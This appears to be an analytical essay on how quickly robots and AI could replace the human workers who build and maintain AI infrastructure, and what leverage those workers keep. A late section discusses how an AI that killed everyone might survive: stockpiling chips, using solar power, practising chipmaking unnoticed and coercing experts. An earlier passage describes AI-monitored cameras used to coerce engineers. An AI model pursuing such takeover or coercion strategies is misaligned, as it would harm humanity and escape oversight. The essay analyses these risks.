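Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, gives self-sufficient AI less than a 10 per cent chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10 or 20 per cent chance that it never happens. In years of reporting on robots, he has found that they usually take longer than people expect. He says Waymo's self-driving software already handled 99 per cent of cases correctly ten years ago, but it was very hard to predict when it would handle 99.99 per cent. Waymo's cars now work, but putting them everywhere will still take years.

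Cotra answers that future robot makers will have much more intelligent AI to help them. Past delays are a good guide only if that help makes little difference, and nobody can yet measure how much it will matter.

Lee thinks robot bodies are also a problem. Dancing is fairly easy for a robot, but picking something up without crushing it takes exactly the right force. Clara Collier, who led the conversation, cited the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who argues, as she understood him, that engineers lack the sensors to record the touch signals a robot would need to learn from. She had also heard the reply that self-driving cars use lidar and radar to make up for cameras worse than human eyes, and that robot hands might combine different sensors in the same way.

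Cotra suspects that robots lack good brains more than good bodies. Binder's *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) supports this view with examples of machines under human control. People have used remote manipulators to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and have since used remote-controlled machines to build underwater structures and perform surgery. If a person can do a job through a machine, the machine's body is good enough for that job. Binder adds that amputees have farmed and welded with split hooks, which have two rigid fingers and no sense of touch.

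These examples show that a lot of skilled work doesn't require a robot with human hands, but not that robots could do every job in a fab or work quickly enough. Lee concedes that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could manage most tasks, though perhaps only after people redesigned the world's machines with bigger knobs. A ruler building a new power base could design it for such robots from the start, while one who took over existing plants would have to convert them or keep more people.

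Keeping robots in repair may be harder than building capable robot hands. Lee contrasts a human body, which can work for decades, with a prototype that might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a charge and break down after a few days. Suppose each robot breaks down once a week and takes a technician five hours to fix. A technician who works 40 hours a week can maintain eight robots, so a million robots need 125,000 technicians. If each robot breaks down only once a year, they need about 2,400. Until robots can repair one another, these technicians are operators, and they have leverage if the owner can't easily replace them.

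Forecasts that robots will quickly pay for themselves usually leave out repairs. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot could pay for itself in six weeks if it worked around the clock and replaced labour costing $30 an hour. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) assumes a price of $100,000 and estimates less than six months. Binder's robot would do about $5,000 worth of work a week. Five hours of a technician's time at $30 an hour would take only $150 of that, but a new $5,000 part every week would take all of it. Lee's objection therefore depends more on the cost of parts than on technicians' wages. It also applies more to companies than to rulers, who might accept an unprofitable robot if it couldn't go on strike.

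The world would also need many more robots. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, mostly for research or marketing. Assuming that robots become useful enough to cause a huge jump in demand at the end of 2027, they think annual production of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids is clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million is plausible. Lee expects going from a good prototype to 100 million robots or more to take 10 to 20 years. Making 100 million robots at a steady 10 million a year would take ten years, so his range is reasonable unless production keeps accelerating.

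People would have to build the first of these robots. Denain and Rivière calculate that factories making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 40,000 people to build and another 40,000 to 120,000 to run. The world's current supply of precision reducers, the gears that let a small motor lift a heavy limb, is enough for only about 500,000 humanoids a year. A ruler who wanted to replace people with robots quickly would depend on the workers who make these gears, at least until other factories learned to make them.

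### Tasks that are hard to reach

Even excellent robots might leave many small jobs for people. Lee mentions miners, loggers and the people who climb telephone poles or move through crawl spaces to connect cables. If robots can do 99 per cent of the work at a mine in Chile that supplies something AI needs, someone still has to be there to do the rest. Lee expects companies to prefer simple machines that do most of a task cheaply, with a person nearby to bring parts and fix breakdowns.

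Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over these remaining tasks. She compares them to language models, which learned to write code, hold conversations and answer history questions at about the same time because they trained on a broad range of material. The comparison may be too optimistic, because the internet already held a huge amount of text for training language models, while engineers have to collect most data on physical work themselves, which is expensive.

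Economists disagree about how much the last few tasks left to people would matter. Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. Jones and Tonetti assume in their model that every task is essential, so total output stays finite even if the output of some tasks is infinite. They call the tasks that limit total output "weak links".

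Both arguments can be true, because 20-fold growth is enormous but finite. Binder's argument implies worse prospects for the last human workers, since it assumes that millions of former workers could replace them, which wouldn't be true if the task took rare skill.

### What chip workers know

Lee's best example of rare skill is the chip industry. If everyone who works in it vanished but the machines and textbooks remained, he thinks it quite possible that the rest of humanity would need decades to restart the factories. Thousands of people in Taiwan know things that may not be in any manual, such as which settings stop a particular machine from causing a particular fault.

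Nobody has tested this, and a real walkout would be less severe. At Suez, a few experienced pilots stayed and taught the newcomers, but in Lee's example there is no one left who could teach. The example is more useful as a warning about losing a whole profession than as an estimate of how long a fab owner would take to replace strikers.

Cotra has two replies. One is that companies will have trained AI on the workers' tacit knowledge before anyone vanishes, because automating the work is profitable. Lee questions how profitable it would be, since a fab might not run much faster without people. Cotra and Collier answer that the main benefit would be more fabs, because demand for AI chips is growing faster than TSMC's capacity and new sites struggle to find trained staff. If they are right, the staff shortage that gives chip workers leverage today also gives companies a strong reason to automate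 their jobs.

Her other reply is that AI could work out the missing knowledge itself, by reading the textbooks and improving through trial and error. The workers couldn't prevent this by keeping quiet. But the AI would have to experiment on real machines, and a wafer takes months to become finished chips. Measurements along the way would reveal some mistakes sooner, but even a very intelligent system could wait a long time for results. An owner with a large stock of chips could accept the delay, while one racing a rival might have to keep the existing workers.

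### Unskilled workers with expert instructions

AI might have the knowledge to do a job long before it has a robot that can do it. Cotra asked Lee about an intermediate case in which people without special training wear cameras and earpieces and follow instructions from AI. She suggested that a thousand such people might be enough to sustain a population of AI systems. Lee agreed that a society run this way could be possible a decade or more before robots could do everything cost-effectively. But he thought it would take tens of millions of people, and he hoped they wouldn't put up with it.

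Expert technicians would have the most to lose. If instructions through an earpiece let ordinary electricians take over their work within weeks, and the plant could run unattended for two months, the owner could replace the technicians before output fell. The plant would still need as many people, but the technicians would have no leverage.

Together, the unskilled workers would have some leverage, because the machines would stop if nobody agreed to wear an earpiece. But they would find it much harder to use than skilled technicians would. Thirty technicians at one site can quickly agree to stop work, but if any healthy adult could do the job, strikers would have to persuade a large part of the population not to replace them.

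Cameras would also make it easier to coerce engineers, whose work a guard can't judge. An AI could watch what an engineer sees, compare it with what the engineer should be checking, and detect when the engineer is only pretending to look.

The method has practical limits. Someone who has never welded won't make a good weld just by hearing one described, and AI can't pass on knowledge it doesn't have. The remote advice given to Afghan mechanics in 2021 didn't get their helicopters flying in time, though their circumstances were terrible. AI systems already manage people on a very small scale. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) describes a real café and a shop where AI managers deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. Binder says watching Claude run a small store is a bit like watching a child run a lemonade stand. Guiding a novice through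 repairing a chipmaking machine would be far harder.

### The industrial explosion

Davidson and Hadshar use the term "industrial explosion" for machines building more machines at an increasing rate. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they describe as a rough research note, divides this process into three stages. At first, AI directs human workers. Later, robots and other machines take over the physical work, including building more robots. Eventually, extremely small machines might build almost anything and double in number within days or weeks.

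The first stage might increase physical output about tenfold. Forethought estimates that AI guidance could make workers twice as productive and better management could triple firms' output. The number of manual workers could also double, as people who lost office jobs to AI looked for other work. Multiplying these gives 12, which Forethought rounds to 10. The estimate assumes that average workers and firms can get close to the best ones, and that all the extra workers would have enough machines and materials.

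Owners would therefore need more builders at first and fewer later. Binder likewise expects investors to outbid one another for construction workers and machinery, and thinks more people might work in factories during the boom. Builders' wages would probably rise, but their political leverage might not, because owners would have twice as many manual workers to choose from and AI could teach the newcomers. Builders who managed to organise would have a reason to act early in the boom, before robots could do their work.

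In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether authoritarian governments might have an advantage in an industrial explosion, even if they had lost the race to AGI. One possible advantage is that they could order people into AI-directed jobs. Forethought notes that in other countries, regulation and limits on how fast people can adapt could slow the explosion.

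Forethought's estimates for the second stage are rougher. US manufacturing produces about half the value of its physical capital each year, which suggests that machines could copy themselves in about two years, or perhaps one with good AI in control. A second method estimates how soon a robot could pay for its own construction. It gives five months, or between one and two years after allowing for the cost of building new factories quickly. Savings on human planning and design might reduce that to about a year. The note gives an overall estimate of about a year in one place and a few years in another.

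Binder gets a similar answer from more detailed data. He uses the US government's input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries bought from the others in 2017. He calculates that if robots did all the work, factories, mines and power plants could make more of themselves fast enough to double physical output roughly every year. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* and *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2*, two LessWrong posts that explain the method in detail, show how much the result depends on the assumptions.

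| Assumption | Time to double | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment runs around the clock, with some downtime | About 11 months | *Part 1* |
| Equipment runs for today's usual hours | About 15 months | *Part 2* |
| The same hours, but robots and computing cost ten times as much | Just over two years | *Part 1* |
| Half of all output goes to people instead of new equipment | 20 months | Binder |
| The first doubling of energy output, starting from today's economy | Four to five years | *Part 2* |

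The first doubling takes longer because today's economy makes too many consumer goods and too few machines. *Part 2* also gives a simplified model. Let *g* be the yearly growth rate of the automated sector, *κ* the value of capital needed to produce a dollar of output a year, and *s* the share of national output that investors put into the sector each year. The time until the automated sector produces as much as the whole original economy is

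*T* = (1/*g*) × ln(1 + *gκ*/*s*).

Investment has little effect on *T*, because most of the growth comes from machines that the sector builds for itself. The economy doubles in about five years if investors put in 13 per cent of national output each year, and in about twelve years if they put in 0.1 per cent. A ruler with a small but completely automated industry could therefore become very powerful without much help from the rest of the economy.

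"Completely automated" is a very demanding condition, and *Part 1* concedes that it may never be met. All of Binder's doubling times begin after AI and robots can do every necessary job, so they can't be used to estimate when that will happen, and Lee could accept them without changing his forecast. The figures also assume no new technology, which makes them conservative in one respect, since *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* notes that factories without people would need less capital and fewer services.

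Advanced chips could be a bottleneck. In a discussion of *Part 1*, one reader argued that chip production might be especially hard to expand. The post's author replied that chips make up only a small part of the necessary capital, but admitted to not having studied the problem in detail. A small industry can still limit a large one if nothing can replace what it makes. The chip industry may therefore be one of Jones and Tonetti's weak links, even if it hardly affects the totals in Binder's tables.

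*The Limits to Explosive Growth*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, objects more generally that models of explosive growth often assume doubling all the machines doubles output. If the true increase is even slightly smaller, growth eventually slows. This is a serious objection to forecasts of unlimited growth, but it is less reassuring for builders, because a ruler might need only two or three doublings.

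A ruler might not need the automated economy to grow. Binder's growth rates are what remains after the economy has replaced its worn-out equipment, so an economy that could only just replace everything would have zero growth and still no renewal dependency. How fast machines could multiply matters a great deal in a race between rivals, but builders lose their last source of leverage as soon as machines can do the whole job of replacement, even slowly.

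Binder compares a fully automated state to one that lives on oil revenue, where rulers can often ignore their people. Iran in 1978 was such a state, and its oil workers helped bring down the Shah. Oil had made him less dependent on taxpayers but more dependent on the people who produced it. An automated ruler would have a similar dependence for as long as it took a few thousand people to keep the machines running.

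### What would happen if the people disappeared

The research group AI Impacts argues that AI that killed everyone today would probably destroy itself too. The LessWrong version of the argument is titled *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself* (TAI stands for "transformative AI"). Data centres depend on a power grid that people run and repair. When their chips wear out, they need replacements from a global supply chain, and much of the knowledge needed to run it exists only in engineers' heads.

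An AI might be able to learn all of these jobs, but AI Impacts argues that it couldn't be confident of this without trying them first, and that people would notice it practising chipmaking or running its own grid much more easily than they would notice it lying about its goals. The AI could also try to persuade or force the existing experts to help, but it would have to get help from every necessary group, across many countries, which is much harder than persuading a few people it chose.

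One reader replied that AI would obviously need people for some time, but that the argument exaggerates the difficulties because it ignores how an AI would try to solve them. An AI that expected to lose its suppliers could stockpile chips, run them gently and use solar panels instead of the grid. It might then have years to learn to make more chips. This reply is convincing about chips, which can last a long time, but less convincing about everything else a new industry would need at once. An AI that had robots before the people disappeared would be in a much better position than one that had to build them first.

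The argument is about AI acting against everyone. A human ruler would be under less pressure, because the ruler could keep paying most suppliers and would have to replace only those who refused. But the point about practice applies to rulers too. A ruler who has never run a fab without its staff doesn't know whether it can be done, and neither do the staff. Each side may overestimate its strength, which is one of Fearon's explanations for why bargaining fails. The ruler could find out by building an unstaffed fab, but its workers and suppliers would probably realize what the ruler was planning.

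### Observations that would favour each forecast

Cotra and Lee agree on much of what to watch over the next few years, including how quickly humanoid robots improve. Lee is especially interested in the robots' cost and how easy they are to repair. He says a rapid rise in the number of humanoid robots, even ones with mediocre hands, would be a sign that he was wrong. Cotra says she would push back her forecast for robots if general-purpose robotics stagnated.

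Cotra and Lee disagree about how much progress specialised robots would represent. Cotra would count any robot that took over tasks in mines, fabs or power plants as progress. Lee thinks specialised robots could do 95 to 99 per cent of a job and still leave an essential part for people, so he would be more impressed by humanoids that could take over whole jobs. The table lists further signs of progress.

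| What to watch | Would favour Cotra | Would favour Lee |
|---|---|---|
| Robot hands | Steady improvement at falling cost | Little progress in touch and grip |
| Humanoid robots | Rapid growth in productive use | Few in use, even as other robots improve |
| Repairs | Robots run for months and repair one another | Technicians visit every few days |
| AI supply chain | Staffing falls in mines, fabs and power plants alike | People remain at every site to do the last few tasks |
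| New fabs | AI helps inexperienced staff to start production | Companies still have to send in experts |

An earlier sign that workers are losing their leverage would be newcomers successfully running a plant with instructions from AI. A company could test this by sending home the usual technicians at a working plant and letting newcomers take over. The trial would have to last longer than the plant can run unattended, since otherwise a good result might only mean that nothing had broken yet. If the newcomers could also deal with rare faults, the technicians would have lost most of their leverage, even if robots were still decades from doing the work.
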